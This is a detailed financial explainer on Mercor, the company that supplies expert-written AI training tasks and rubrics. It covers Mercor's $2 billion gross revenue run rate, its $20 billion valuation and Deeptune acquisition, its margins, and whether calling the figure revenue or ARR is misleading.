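# Mercor's $2 billion revenue run rate, $20 billion valuation and purchase of Deeptune

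## What is Mercor, and what did it announce in July 2026?

Mercor is a San Francisco company that recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers, engineers and other professionals to help train and test artificial intelligence. Most of its customers are AI labs, which train their own large general-purpose models. The labs pay Mercor for tasks, reference answers and scoring rules that take professional knowledge to write, and Mercor pays the professionals, usually by the hour.

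SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026) covered three pieces of news about Mercor from July 2026. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive and a co-founder, wrote on X that revenue had passed a pace of $2 billion a year in June, double the pace of four months earlier. Bloomberg reported that Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion. On 9 July, Mercor announced the purchase of Deeptune, a New York startup that builds imitation workplace software in which AI agents (models that carry out work in many steps, using software tools) can practise. Foody had invested his own money in Deeptune that March. On 10 November 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at the $20 billion valuation, as Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*.

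### From hiring service to AI supplier

Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, high-school debate teammates, founded Mercor in January 2023 while studying at Georgetown and Harvard. The idea came out of a three-week hackathon in São Paulo. Mercor would hire out graduates of the Indian Institutes of Technology, who had trouble finding jobs that matched their skills, to American companies that wanted programmers. The first client agreed to pay $500 a week for a developer. Mercor passed about 70% of that to the engineer, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Meet the world’s youngest self-made billionaire, who skipped finals*. The founders wrote software to read résumés, conduct interviews and decide whom to hire, and within nine months the company was taking in money at a rate of $1 million a year.

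The fullest account of what happened next is Quinn's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, a profile that Felicis, one of Mercor's investors, published and that rests largely on the founders' memories. In August 2023 a customer introduced the founders to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and two days later they met its founding team. xAI was still in pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of existing data, and it did not yet need human experts. The founders left convinced that the labs soon would. Until then, most of the human work in AI training had been low-skilled, either labelling data or giving basic feedback on a model's output. Quinn writes that the returns on such work were falling as the models improved. The labs would need a fast way to find and vet highly skilled people, and Mercor had already built one for engineers.

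Mercor at first agreed to recruit more than 1,000 engineers for Scale AI, an older data-labelling company that dealt with the labs directly. By Mercor's account, it began selling to the labs itself after the engineers complained of missed pay and a badly run platform. Scale later sued Mercor, alleging that it had misappropriated documents on customer strategy, and then dropped the case, according to Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies. By 2026 Mercor was telling potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Foody and Hiremath now share the job of chief executive, and Contrary Research lists Midha as chairman of the board.

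Mercor's business has changed since the São Paulo deal, but it still makes money the same way. It charges a client, pays most of the money to the person who does the work, and keeps the rest.

### How an expert project works

A project starts with work that a customer wants its model to do better, such as contract review. Mercor's *Contract Lawyer* listing offers $90 to $120 an hour to US-qualified lawyers who have drafted and negotiated commercial contracts. It describes the customer only as "a leading AI company", but the page also names Ivo, which makes contract-review software and is probably the customer. Lawyers do similar work for the labs at $55 to $150 an hour or more, according to Mercor's *Explore open AI roles for lawyers*.

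Mercor's recruitment is partly automated. Applicants send a résumé and, for some projects, take a short test. The test for the *Attorney / Legal Expert (Real Estate / Energy)* role takes about 15 minutes and covers energy and property law. Sacra describes a 20-minute video interview conducted by an AI system, with part spent on the candidate's experience and part on a case study. Successful applicants work remotely as independent contractors. Mercor pays them weekly and reserves the right to extend, shorten or end a project.

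The contract lawyers then write realistic contracts, company playbooks, redlines and grading criteria. A playbook is a company's list of the terms it will and will not accept, and a redline is a marked-up copy of a contract showing the changes one side wants. Suppose a playbook limits the company's liability to one year's fees. The lawyer drafts a contract as the other side might send it, with a clause that leaves liability unlimited, and then prepares the redline that a senior colleague would send back. Finally, the lawyer writes the rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a model's attempt at the same job. One criterion might be "The redline caps liability at one year's fees."

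It is not publicly known how carefully Mercor checks such material for paying customers, but the company has described how it made one of its own benchmarks, or standard tests. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 256 experts from Mercor's network wrote 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The experts could test drafts on leading models and revise them based on the results. Each criterion in a task's rubric had to be a short statement that a grader could mark true or false, and it could cover only something essential to the answer. The law tasks had between four and five criteria on average, and the experts estimated that each task would take a professional about 2.4 hours. They also wrote a correct answer, called a "gold output", and graded it against the rubric to make sure the two agreed. For a fifth of the tasks, experts who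 had not helped write or review them did the work from scratch. This revealed a minor fault in one task in ten, and Mercor applied the corrections to the whole set.

What the customer gets at the end is a package of tasks, reference answers and rubrics, which it can use in two ways.

It can test a model. In APEX-Agents, a second AI model reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or not met. On a sample of 747 judgments, the grading model agreed with human experts 98.5% of the time. An agent passes a task only if it meets all the criteria, and the best agent in January 2026 passed 25.9% of the corporate-law tasks.

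The customer can also train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the behaviour that scored well. Vidgen and colleagues consider the share of criteria met more informative for this than a pass or fail, because it rewards partial progress. A contract review that meets three of four criteria fails the test but still scores 75% in training. Sacra reports that a model trained on nearly 2,000 of Mercor's cases ranked first on the company's corporate-law benchmark. It passed 26.6% of the tasks, with an average score of 54.8%.

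Some projects involve only grading. In its *Legal Expert* listing for Project Donna, Mercor sought specialists in fields such as export controls to review finished work for a total of 24 to 30 hours. Other projects need software for an agent to work in. Foody (2026), in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, explains the purchase by saying that Mercor's experts were already writing the tasks and the means of scoring them, and Deeptune built the applications in which the tasks run.

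### How many experts there are

Mercor says its network has more than five million experts. When the November round closed, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, described all of them as "getting paid to train frontier AI models". This cannot be true of current work, because Mercor says that it pays its experts $4 million a day and that tens of thousands of professionals earn an average of more than $95 an hour. At that rate, $4 million pays for about 42,000 hours of work, and dividing it among five million people would give each of them 80 cents a day.

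Sacra counts more than 30,000 people working in a given week. If they share the same payments, each works roughly ten hours a week, which is plausible for professionals who do this alongside a job.

The gap between the two numbers comes from the way Mercor recruits. Its advertisement for *Legal Expert (J.D./LL.B.)* stays open whether or not there is any work that week. Lawyers who answer it join a pool that Mercor draws on when a project begins. The five million therefore seem to be people who have signed up, many of whom may never have had a paid assignment. Other counts fall in between. Contrary Research says Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025. Sacra reports more than 100,000 contractors hired to date and a talent pool of over 300,000. The latter figure is either old or restricted to people who passed some screening.

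Revenue depends on the hours that customers pay for, and the weekly count is a much better guide to those hours than the size of the pool. A large pool still has commercial value because a single project can involve more than 5,000 contractors, often hired at short notice.

### What the financial terms mean

Reports on Mercor use several measures of size, which differ widely for a fast-growing company that pays most of its revenue to experts. For example, suppose a company bills its customers $5 million in January and $1 million more each month, reaching $10 million in June. It pays experts $7 million of the June total and has no other direct costs. Investors then pay $60 million for 5% of its shares.

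| Term | Meaning | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | One month's revenue multiplied by twelve: a pace, and not a year's actual sales | $120 million in June |
| Period revenue | Revenue actually earned over a stated span | $45 million from January to June |
| Gross revenue | Everything customers pay, before the company pays its experts | $10 million in June |
| Net revenue | What is left of gross revenue after the experts' pay | $3 million in June |
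| Gross margin | The share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the work | 30% |
| Valuation | The price of the whole company, worked out from what investors pay for a part of it | $1.2 billion |

The company's valuation is ten times its gross revenue run rate and 33 times its net revenue run rate, so judging whether the valuation is high requires knowing which revenue is meant.

Mercor's $2 billion run rate is gross, which implies that customers paid about $167 million in June 2026. Gross revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, according to financial documents seen by The Information. The two figures are compatible because monthly revenue had risen steeply by June.

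ARR, or annual recurring revenue, comes from companies that sell subscriptions, where a customer who pays this month will normally pay next month too. Startups and reporters now often use the label for any run rate. The Information used it for Mercor's in early 2025, after explaining that the figure typically means the past month's revenue times twelve. In *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, Lazarus (2026) quotes Foody using both terms in one sentence, on growth "from a $1 billion revenue run rate to $2 billion in ARR". Mercor's expert work comes in projects that end, so "run rate" is the safer name for the number.

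### Chronology, October 2025 to November 2026

- 28 October 2025: Mercor completed a $350 million funding round at a valuation of $10 billion, with Felicis as lead investor.
- 6 February 2026: The law firm that advised Mercor announced the purchase of Sepal AI, a maker of training data and environments for reinforcement learning, in Orrick's *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026). Deeptune was thus not Mercor's first acquisition.
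- March 2026: Mercor's run rate reached $1 billion. Deeptune raised $43 million, some of it from Foody. Late in the month Mercor suffered a data breach, after which Meta suspended its work with the company, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.
- June 2026: The run rate passed $2 billion.
- 9 July 2026: Mercor announced the Deeptune purchase without giving a price, and Bloomberg reported the funding talks. Mercor said it already held at least one term sheet (an investor's written offer, usually not binding) at $20 billion, as Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, noted the next day.
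- 10 July 2026: Mercor was seeking $500 million and planned to close the round by the end of the month, according to Nieva (2026), in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd*.
- End of October 2026: The run rate had reached $3 billion, by Sacra's estimate.
- 10 November 2026: Mercor announced the completed round, more than three months later than planned and half as large again, at $750 million. Part of the money went to employees who sold shares in a tender, and Mercor has not said how much. The company had opened offices in New York and London during the year, and it plans one in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

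## How fast did Mercor's revenue grow?

Mercor's run rate rose from about $1 million at the end of 2023 to $3 billion in October 2026. Its actual revenue was about $361 million in 2025 and $614 million in the first half of 2026. All of these figures are gross.

Mercor is a private company, and most of what outsiders know about its growth comes from figures it chose to announce for single months. An exception is the half-year total in the documents that The Information saw, which helps check whether the monthly figures are consistent.

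### Run rates from 2023 to 2026

The only year-end figures for 2023 and 2024 are outside estimates. Sacra puts the run rate at $1 million at the end of 2023 and $34.6 million at the end of 2024. Foody's statements imply a later date for the $1 million. According to The Information, he wrote in spring 2025 that Mercor had gone from $1 million to $100 million in 11 months, which would put the $1 million in about April 2024. In July 2026 he told Lazarus that the company had gone from $1 million to $2 billion in 24 months, which would put the $1 million in about June 2024.

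These dates can all be right if revenue was flat for a time. Mercor reached a $1 million run rate within nine months of its founding in January 2023, and it seems to have stayed near that level for half a year or more. Foody counts from the end of that period. The climb to $2 billion took 30 months if counted from the end of 2023.

A single order may have ended the period of flat revenue. In early 2024 Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers, according to Feedbagel's *How AI Startups Like Mercor Are Capitalizing on the AI Data Boom*. The amount Scale paid is not public. At $500 a week per developer, the rate Mercor's first client had agreed to pay, 1,200 engineers would bring in about $31 million a year, roughly thirty times Mercor's run rate at the time.

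From 2025 on, most of the figures come from Mercor. TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* reports that the company gave a run rate of $75 million in February 2025 and that Foody posted a figure of $100 million in March. The $450 million in the headline came from one unnamed person, who said Mercor was approaching it. Mercor's leadership then told Forbes that the run rate had reached $500 million by September, according to Particle News' *Mercor's 10 billion valuation makes its 22 year old founders the youngest*.

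Sacra's profile gives the latest figure, $3 billion, as an estimate. Foody also posted on X that gross revenue was running at $3 billion a year and that gross sales in the latest month were $250 million, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). The annual figure is twelve times the monthly one, so the two are not independent evidence. Foody's official announcement of the November funding round did not mention revenue.

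| Date | Run rate | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $1 million | Sacra | Outside estimate |
| End of 2024 | $34.6 million | Sacra | Outside estimate |
| February 2025 | $75 million | TechCrunch | Company statement |
| March 2025 | $100 million | TechCrunch | Foody on X |
| About September 2025 | Nearly $450 million | TechCrunch | One unnamed person |
| September 2025 | $500 million | Particle News | Company statement to Forbes |
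| End of 2025 | $760 million | Sacra | Outside estimate |
| February or March 2026 | $1 billion | Lazarus | Foody in an interview |
| June 2026 | Just over $2 billion | Riley | Foody on X |
| October 2026 | $3 billion | EconoTimes | Foody on X |

### Who first reported the $2 billion, and when was it $1 billion?

Foody posted the $2 billion figure on X. Riley links to the post, whose identifying number dates it to 6 July 2026. Lazarus links to a short item in The Information, which probably came first because The Information labelled it an exclusive. Either way, Foody has confirmed the figure, and no outsider is known to have counted June's sales independently.

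Accounts of the growth that led up to June disagree more seriously. Foody said that the run rate had doubled from $1 billion in four months. *AI初创公司收入加速狂飙 最快4个月ARR翻倍* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 中财网, gives the same interval and adds that the run rate had been $500 million the previous September. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, says that revenue had doubled since the start of the year. Lazarus writes that the run rate was up from $1 billion "last year", although the same article later gives Foody's four months. The earliest date for reaching $1 billion is September, evidently September 2025, in a news blurb on Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mercor News & Updates*.

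Mercor's 2025 revenue all but rules out its having reached a $1 billion run rate in September of that year. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, so its 2025 revenue was about $361 million. A $1 billion run rate is $83 million a month. Had Mercor reached that rate in September and kept it, it would have taken in $333 million in the last four months of 2025, leaving $28 million for January to August. But it took in about $8 million in March alone, and even without further growth it would have taken in $50 million from March to August.

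The company's figure of $500 million for September fits much better. With that figure, if monthly revenue rose by a steady percentage between each pair of dated run rates in the table, revenue for 2025 adds up to about $327 million, within 10% of the $361 million derived from the documents. That is close agreement given that most of the monthly figures are guesses, and it suggests that the 2025 run rates are broadly right, including Sacra's estimate for the end of the year.

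"The start of the year" probably refers loosely to February or March 2026, because Sacra's estimate for the end of December is $760 million, well short of $1 billion.

### Does the half-year revenue fit a $2 billion pace?

Subtracting June's $167 million from the half-year's $614 million leaves $447 million for January to May, or about $89 million a month. That is a pace of just under $1.1 billion a year. The two figures are compatible if June's revenue was nearly twice the monthly average of the previous five months.

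Mercor was far from having earned $2 billion in a year. Its revenue for the 18 months from January 2025 through June 2026 was $975 million. Doubling its revenue for the first half of 2026 gives an annual pace of $1.2 billion, which describes that half as a whole more fairly than June's figure does.

If Sacra's figure for late 2025 is right, the half-year total also rules out one version of Foody's four months, in which February was the $1 billion month and revenue grew steadily to June. In that version, revenue rose by 19% a month, from $83 million in February to $99 million in March, $118 million in April, $140 million in May and $167 million in June. Those five months add up to $607 million and leave only $7 million for January, but by Sacra's figure Mercor was already taking in about $63 million a month at the end of 2025.

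Two other readings do. In the first, the run rate reached $1 billion in March, four months before Foody's post in early July. Steady growth from there gives revenue of $105 million in April and $132 million in May, and a total of $487 million for March through June. That leaves $127 million for January and February, or about $63 million each, the same as Sacra's figure for December. On this reading, Mercor's revenue grew very little at the start of the year and then by 26% a month.

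In the second version, February was the $1 billion month, but growth was uneven. If January's revenue was halfway between December's and February's, March to May would have averaged about $97 million a month, only slightly more than February, and most of the doubling would have come in a jump at the end. A slow spring is conceivable, since Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the data breach in late March. The March version seems more likely because it involves fewer coincidences. In both versions, growth was concentrated towards the end of the half-year, and June's revenue was well above any other month's.

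The 70% figure compares Mercor's revenue in the first six months of 2026 with its revenue in all of 2025. 茄子 describes it as growth over the same period a year earlier, but that would mean Mercor earned $361 million in the first half of 2025, or $60 million a month. The company was then announcing run rates equivalent to $6 million to $8 million a month. The same interpolation puts revenue for the first half of 2025 at roughly $63 million, so revenue grew about tenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

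### Growth rates and Mercor's forecast

The dated run rates are unevenly spaced, so they are easier to compare as growth per month. For example, revenue that doubles in four months grows by about 19% a month, because 1.19 to the fourth power is about two.

| Period | Change in run rate | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to December 2024 | $1 million to $34.6 million | 34% |
| December 2024 to March 2025 | $34.6 million to $100 million | 42% |
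| March to September 2025 | $100 million to $500 million | 31% |
| September to December 2025 | $500 million to $760 million | 15% |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | $760 million to $1 billion | 10% |
| March to June 2026 | $1 billion to $2 billion | 26% (19% if counted from February) |
| June to October 2026 | $2 billion to $3 billion | 11% |

The first rate is an average over a period when growth was flat at first and steep by the end. After that, percentage growth fell as the company got bigger, with spring 2026 the only clear exception. Some of the rates are uncertain because they are calculated from a company statement and an outside estimate. For instance, if the true figure for December 2025 was $850 million instead of $760 million, growth was 19% a month in the last quarter of 2025 and under 6% a month in the following quarter.

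Mercor's growth since the spring has been steadier in dollars than in percentage terms. Monthly sales rose by about $83 million as the run rate went from $1 billion to $2 billion, and by another $83 million or so as it went from $2 billion to $3 billion. The second increase took about as long as the first, or slightly longer. Mercor was therefore adding a similar amount of new business each month in the summer and autumn as in the spring, though that amount was a smaller share of its total sales.

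This was still faster than Mercor had told investors to expect. According to 茄子's July summary, the company forecast a run rate of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. Reaching that from $2 billion in June would have required growth of about 6% a month, which would have put the run rate at about $2.5 billion in October. The $3 billion that Foody announced is a fifth higher than that, and it passed the year-end target two months early.

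Beating the forecast is weaker evidence than it looks. Mercor shared the forecast while raising money, when a company has good reason to choose a target it expects to exceed. The forecast was also for December, and Mercor could in principle pass $2.8 billion in October and fall below it again by the end of the year.

Mercor's actual revenue for 2026 would be just under $2 billion, by a rough estimate that assumes sales rose steadily from June to October and then stay at $250 million a month. About $1.36 billion of that would come in the second half of the year. The full-year total would be roughly what Mercor announced as its annual pace in June.

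### What one month can hide

Mercor sells projects rather than subscriptions, so a customer that has received its tasks and rubrics may not order more. When Foody announced the $100 million run rate in 2025, The Information similarly warned against treating AI startups' revenue the way people used to treat revenue from business software.

The size of Mercor's largest projects makes this a practical problem. If 5,000 experts on one project each worked ten hours a week at $95 an hour, close to the average across Mercor's workforce, their pay would come to about $21 million a month. Experts receive 60% to 70% of what customers spend, according to Sacra, so the customer's bill would be around $30 million. That project would make up nearly a fifth of June's revenue and add about $360 million to the run rate, even if it ended after eight weeks. The real figure could be much lower, since the biggest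 projects may well use lower-paid work, but a few large orders starting or ending in the same month could clearly change the run rate.

The announced figures are also selective. Mercor and Foody publish a run rate when it passes a round number and do not have to publish one after a bad month, so every company figure in the first table was probably a record when Mercor announced it. The series would not show a dip in revenue between announcements. For example, the slow start to 2026 appears only when the announced months are compared with the half-year total.

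Some of the growth in Mercor's monthly sales between June and October may have come from the customers of Deeptune, which it bought in July. Neither company has said how much Deeptune was earning, but a startup that had raised $43 million in March is unlikely to account for much of an $83 million increase in monthly sales.

Foody's account suggests that June's sales were not just inflated by a few unusually large projects, because sales were 50% higher four months later instead of falling back. There is no later figure yet to check October against in the same way. Mercor has not released a revenue total for any period after June, so the $250 million for October rests on Foody's statement alone.

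## How much of the $2 billion does Mercor keep?

Mercor keeps about a third of what its customers pay. Its gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 was 33%, according to 茄子's summary of the documents that The Information saw. At June's revenue pace, that is roughly $660 million a year, and nearly all of the other $1.34 billion goes to experts.

The $660 million is gross profit. Mercor still has to cover its own staff, computing bills and other overheads out of it, and no profit figure for 2026 is public.

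### Where a customer's $100 goes

At the second-quarter margin, Mercor keeps about $33 of every $100 a lab pays it, and about $67 goes to the experts who did the work. In 2025, when the gross margin was about 27%, Mercor kept about $27.

The second-quarter split implies that Mercor had almost no direct costs other than experts' pay. The 2025 margin implies direct costs of $73 per $100 of revenue, which is more than the 60% to 70% of gross revenue that Sacra estimates experts receive. Either experts received slightly more than 70% that year, or Mercor had other direct costs, such as payment fees, of a few dollars per $100.

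An increase of six percentage points is large for a business like this, since it raises gross profit by 22% on the same sales. Mercor's sales were also growing. Its gross profit was about $97 million in all of 2025 and about $55 million in June 2026 alone, if June's margin matched the quarter's. If the margin stayed at 33% until October, gross profit would have reached an annual rate of about $1 billion by then. No margin for a later quarter is public, though Mercor has told investors that it expects further increases.

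Descriptions of Mercor's cut sometimes confuse a mark-up with a share of the price. Contrary Research's profile gives a mark-up of about 35% for February 2024, but elsewhere mentions a "take rate" of about 35%, which would be a share of what the customer pays. If Mercor pays an expert $100 and adds 35%, the customer pays $135 and Mercor keeps 26% of the bill. To keep 35% of the bill, Mercor would have to charge $154. The 35% was probably a mark-up, because 26% is close to both Mercor's 2025 margin and the roughly 30% it kept from its first client. By the second quarter of 2026, the average mark-up had reached about 50%, at which a customer pays $150 for an hour of work by a lawyer who earns $100.

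Mercor typically charges a 30% recruiting fee for permanent hires, according to Sacra. Contrary Research describes the fee as a share of first-year pay but calls the figure an unverified estimate. The employer pays the salary directly, so almost the whole fee is gross profit. Mercor has not said how much it earns from these fees, but hourly work brings in most of its revenue.

Mercor also announces how much it pays experts per day, but the margin this implies depends on whether it counts calendar days or working days. In October 2025 the figure was more than $1.5 million. Mercor seems to mean working days, because over 365 days that would be about $550 million a year, more than the entire $500 million run rate it had reported for September. Over 260 working days it would be $390 million, or about two-thirds of the run rate that Mercor had probably reached by October.

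Its more recent figure of $4 million a day has no clear date. Counted the same way, it comes to $1.04 billion a year, which is 52% of June's run rate and 35% of October's. That amount would be two-thirds of a run rate of about $1.6 billion, which Mercor probably reached around May 2026. The $4 million figure is more likely out of date than a sign of a sudden fall in the experts' share.

### When the whole price counts as revenue

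A company that passes on two-thirds of its revenue may still be right to report all of it. In the US, this depends on ASC 606, the Financial Accounting Standards Board's revenue standard. A company that controls a good or service before the customer receives it is a "principal", and reports the whole price as revenue and its payment to the supplier as a cost. A company that only arranges for someone else to provide the good or service is an "agent", and reports only its fee as revenue.

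The choice changes revenue and gross margin a great deal but leaves profit as it was. For Mercor at the June pace, the two treatments would look roughly like this:

| | Mercor as principal | Mercor as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2 billion | $670 million |
| Experts' pay, shown as a cost | $1.33 billion | None |
| Gross profit | $660 million | $660 million |
| Gross margin | 33% | Close to 100% |

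Control is harder to judge for an hour of a lawyer's time than for stock that a shop owns. Under ASC 606, a company controls a service that someone else performs if it has a right to that service and can direct the person to provide it to the customer on the company's behalf. It also has control if it combines other people's work into a larger product that the customer ordered. For doubtful cases, the standard lists three indicators of control, none of them decisive alone: the company is mainly responsible to the customer for the work, is free to set the price, and risks a loss if no customer buys.

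Common descriptions of Mercor do not settle whether it is an agent or a principal, so the details of how it works are more useful. gadallon's *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* calls it a middleman between the labs and freelance experts, which sounds like an agent. The newsletter of the podcast This Week in Startups calls it a "next-generation staffing agency", but staffing agencies, despite the name, usually report as principals.

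Mercor appears to have a good deal of control. According to Contrary Research, it interviews applicants, chooses whom to engage, and has them sign its terms of work and an agreement assigning intellectual property. Many customers receive finished material instead of hours of labour. This material includes what SiliconANGLE calls verifiers, which determine whether an AI agent completed a task correctly. If Mercor specifies, checks and assembles this material before delivery, it is turning the experts' work into a product of its own.

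Other projects are less clear. Some experts need accounts in the customer's own tools, such as Slack, and the customer may be directing their daily work. It also matters whether experts assign their rights to Mercor or directly to the customer.

Some evidence suggests that Mercor takes responsibility for its workers. Sacra cites Forbes reports of manipulated bonus payments and suspected North Korean infiltration of the expert network. Mercor replied that it had recovered the fraudulent payments and that they had cost customers nothing. A principal would be expected to behave this way, but a contract showing whether Mercor has to redo rejected work at its own expense would be better evidence.

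Mercor's pricing is another reason to treat it as a principal. It sets the experts' pay for each project, charges customers a higher rate and keeps the difference. Its prices to customers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how freely it sets them for its largest buyers.

The risk indicator is the weakest for Mercor. Mercor engages experts when a project begins and can end the work early, so it should rarely have to pay for hours that no customer wants. Data made in advance may be an exception. Mercor's website advertises "off-the-shelf data", and if Mercor paid experts to produce it before finding a buyer, Mercor bore the risk that it wouldn't sell. Mercor may also have to pay experts before a customer pays its bill, but that is credit risk, which the standard-setters dropped from the list of indicators in 2016.

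Reporting the whole price as revenue therefore looks defensible for most of Mercor's work, and the case for it looks strongest where Mercor delivers finished tasks and rubrics. For permanent hires, Mercor should report only its fee.

Mercor's accounts and accounting policy are not public, nor is any auditor's opinion on that policy. But the reported gross margin of 27% or 33% makes sense only if the whole price is revenue and the experts' pay is a cost, so the documents that The Information saw evidently treat Mercor as a principal. This is weaker evidence than audited accounts, because a company can present its figures to investors in ways that ASC 606 would not allow.

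In October 2025, workers filed a class action in California accusing Mercor and OpenAI of misclassifying employees as independent contractors. Mercor can consistently say that it controls the service it sells and that its experts are independent, because the accounting rule and employment law test control differently. Losing the employment argument would be expensive, since overtime, benefits and payroll taxes would come out of Mercor's third of the revenue.

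### How other companies report

Robert Half, a US staffing company that places accountants, lawyers and technology workers, counts the full price clients pay for its contract staff as revenue. It says in its annual reports that it does this because it finds and chooses the workers, sets their prices and bears the loss if a client does not pay. Including its consulting subsidiary and fees for permanent hires, it had revenue of about $5.8 billion and a gross margin of about 39% in 2024. ManpowerGroup, which does more industrial and clerical staffing, had a gross margin of about 17% that year. Mercor's 33% is within the normal range for staffing.

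Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, mostly reports as an agent. Clients spent about $4 billion through it in 2024, and its revenue was $769 million. The exception is "managed services", where Upwork engages the freelancers itself, takes responsibility for the project and reports the whole price as revenue. Mercor's expert projects are much more like managed services than like the marketplace.

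Uber publishes both its gross bookings, the total value of the rides and deliveries ordered through its service, and its revenue, which is mostly what remains after drivers, couriers and restaurants take their share. In the second quarter of 2025, revenue was $12.7 billion, as The Information reported, on gross bookings of $46.8 billion.

| Company | Period | Customers' spending | Reported revenue | Share kept after direct payments |
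|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | 2024 | About $5.8 billion | About $5.8 billion | 39% |
| Upwork | 2024 | $4.0 billion | $769 million | 19% |
| Uber | Second quarter of 2025 | $46.8 billion | $12.7 billion | 27% |
| Mercor | June 2026, annual pace | $2 billion | $2 billion | 33% |

The last column is only roughly comparable, because Upwork and Uber each count the full price as revenue for a minority of their business. Contracts can greatly affect how much revenue a company reports. In 2022, after court rulings on its drivers' status and its obligations to passengers, Uber rewrote its contracts in Britain and began counting the whole fare there as revenue, though the ride was much the same for passengers.

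If Mercor reported revenue the way Uber does in most countries, it would have announced a revenue run rate of about $670 million in July, with the $2 billion as gross bookings.

### Was the $2 billion headline misleading?

Several writers warned about the $2 billion figure. Dina told readers to "read the footnotes" and listed gross revenue first among the things behind the headline. This Week in Startups calculated that Mercor "gets to keep" $600 million to $800 million after paying its experts, a range that includes the $660 million implied by the margin. Sacra lists the gap between gross and net revenue as a business risk because the headline figures "substantially overstate the economics retained by Mercor".

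In Mercor's defence, some of the earliest coverage labelled the figure as gross. This Week in Startups attributed "gross annualized revenue" to The Information and printed "gross" in capitals when it explained the payments to experts. The Information also used the word for the half-year total and in a follow-up column, which gives Mercor's gross revenue two years earlier as just $10 million. Foody used it too, in a post about October's sales. But others left the word out. SiliconANGLE reported Foody's July post as a statement about "annualized revenue", and Lazarus wrote "ARR".

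The $2 billion is a fair measure of how much customers spend through Mercor, and as a principal Mercor could properly call it revenue. But comparing it with the revenue of a company that has much lower direct costs is misleading. A software company with $2 billion in sales and a 75% gross margin has $1.5 billion left after direct costs, more than twice as much as Mercor.

Investors have reacted strongly to this kind of difference at OpenAI. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the $68 billion the press had been using. An unnamed source said the higher figure was gross and included the revenue of OpenAI's partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's numbers, while the lower one was net. The Nasdaq index fell 1.25% that day, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI,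 fell 8% (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Moving from gross to net reduced OpenAI's figure by about a quarter and would reduce Mercor's by two-thirds.

### Why "ARR" is a doubtful label

Garfinkle (2025) explains in *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty 'ARR'* why annual recurring revenue (ARR) suited subscription software. Customers typically paid for a year's access for each user, and few left. Companies also kept ARR separate from revenue already booked and from the value of signed contracts that had not started. ARR was therefore a reasonable forecast of the next year's sales.

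The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* (2026) lists three conditions for using ARR to value a company: customers keep renewing, changing supplier is costly, and serving one more customer costs almost nothing. The article is about AI labs that charge for access to their models, but the conditions are useful for judging Mercor too. Mercor fails the third condition, since it pays experts another $67 for every additional $100 of sales. Its customers may well come back, but an unhappy lab can place its next project elsewhere.

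Many AI startups have used the term much more loosely. Six venture capitalists told Garfinkle that founders were counting pilots, one-time deals and contracts not yet in use as recurring revenue. One founder claimed $325,000 in ARR from a two-week pilot, on "good authority" that the customer would keep paying. Palazzolo reports in *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses* that some startups also include nonrecurring consulting fees.

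Another practice is to quote "contracted ARR", which Palazzolo's *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR* defines as revenue that could come from signed contracts once the startup delivers the product. In April 2026, Scott Stevenson, the founder of the legal software company Spellbook, called it "a huge scam in AI startups", according to lesbarclays's *How AI Startups Hallucinate Their Revenue Metrics*. In late October, Chang's (2026) *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* reported that founders and investors were still questioning whether companies clearly separate active business from contracts that have not produced sales.

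Even annual figures based on actual sales can differ widely depending on the period used. MiniMax, a Chinese AI lab, announced ARR of more than $800 million in August 2026. Its managers later acknowledged that they had multiplied one week's revenue by 52, according to 虎嗅网. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, published two figures for the end of August. Multiplying the month's revenue by 12 gave about $1.6 billion, while multiplying the last week's revenue by 52 gave more than $2 billion.

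Mercor's method is more conservative than these. The $2 billion is based on a full month of revenue, and there is no public evidence that Mercor included contracts it had yet to deliver. June's sales were about 1.6 times Mercor's monthly average for the first half of 2026. MiniMax's $800 million implies monthly revenue 3.4 times its average for the same period, although that figure is from August and so includes extra growth. The main problem with calling Mercor's number ARR is that the revenue may not be recurring.

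### Profit and cash flow

Mercor made a $6 million profit in the first half of 2025, according to Sacra and Contrary Research. The run rates announced at the time imply revenue of roughly $63 million for those six months, so the profit was about a tenth of revenue. If the year's average gross margin of 27% applied, gross profit was $17 million and Mercor spent about $11 million on everything except direct costs.

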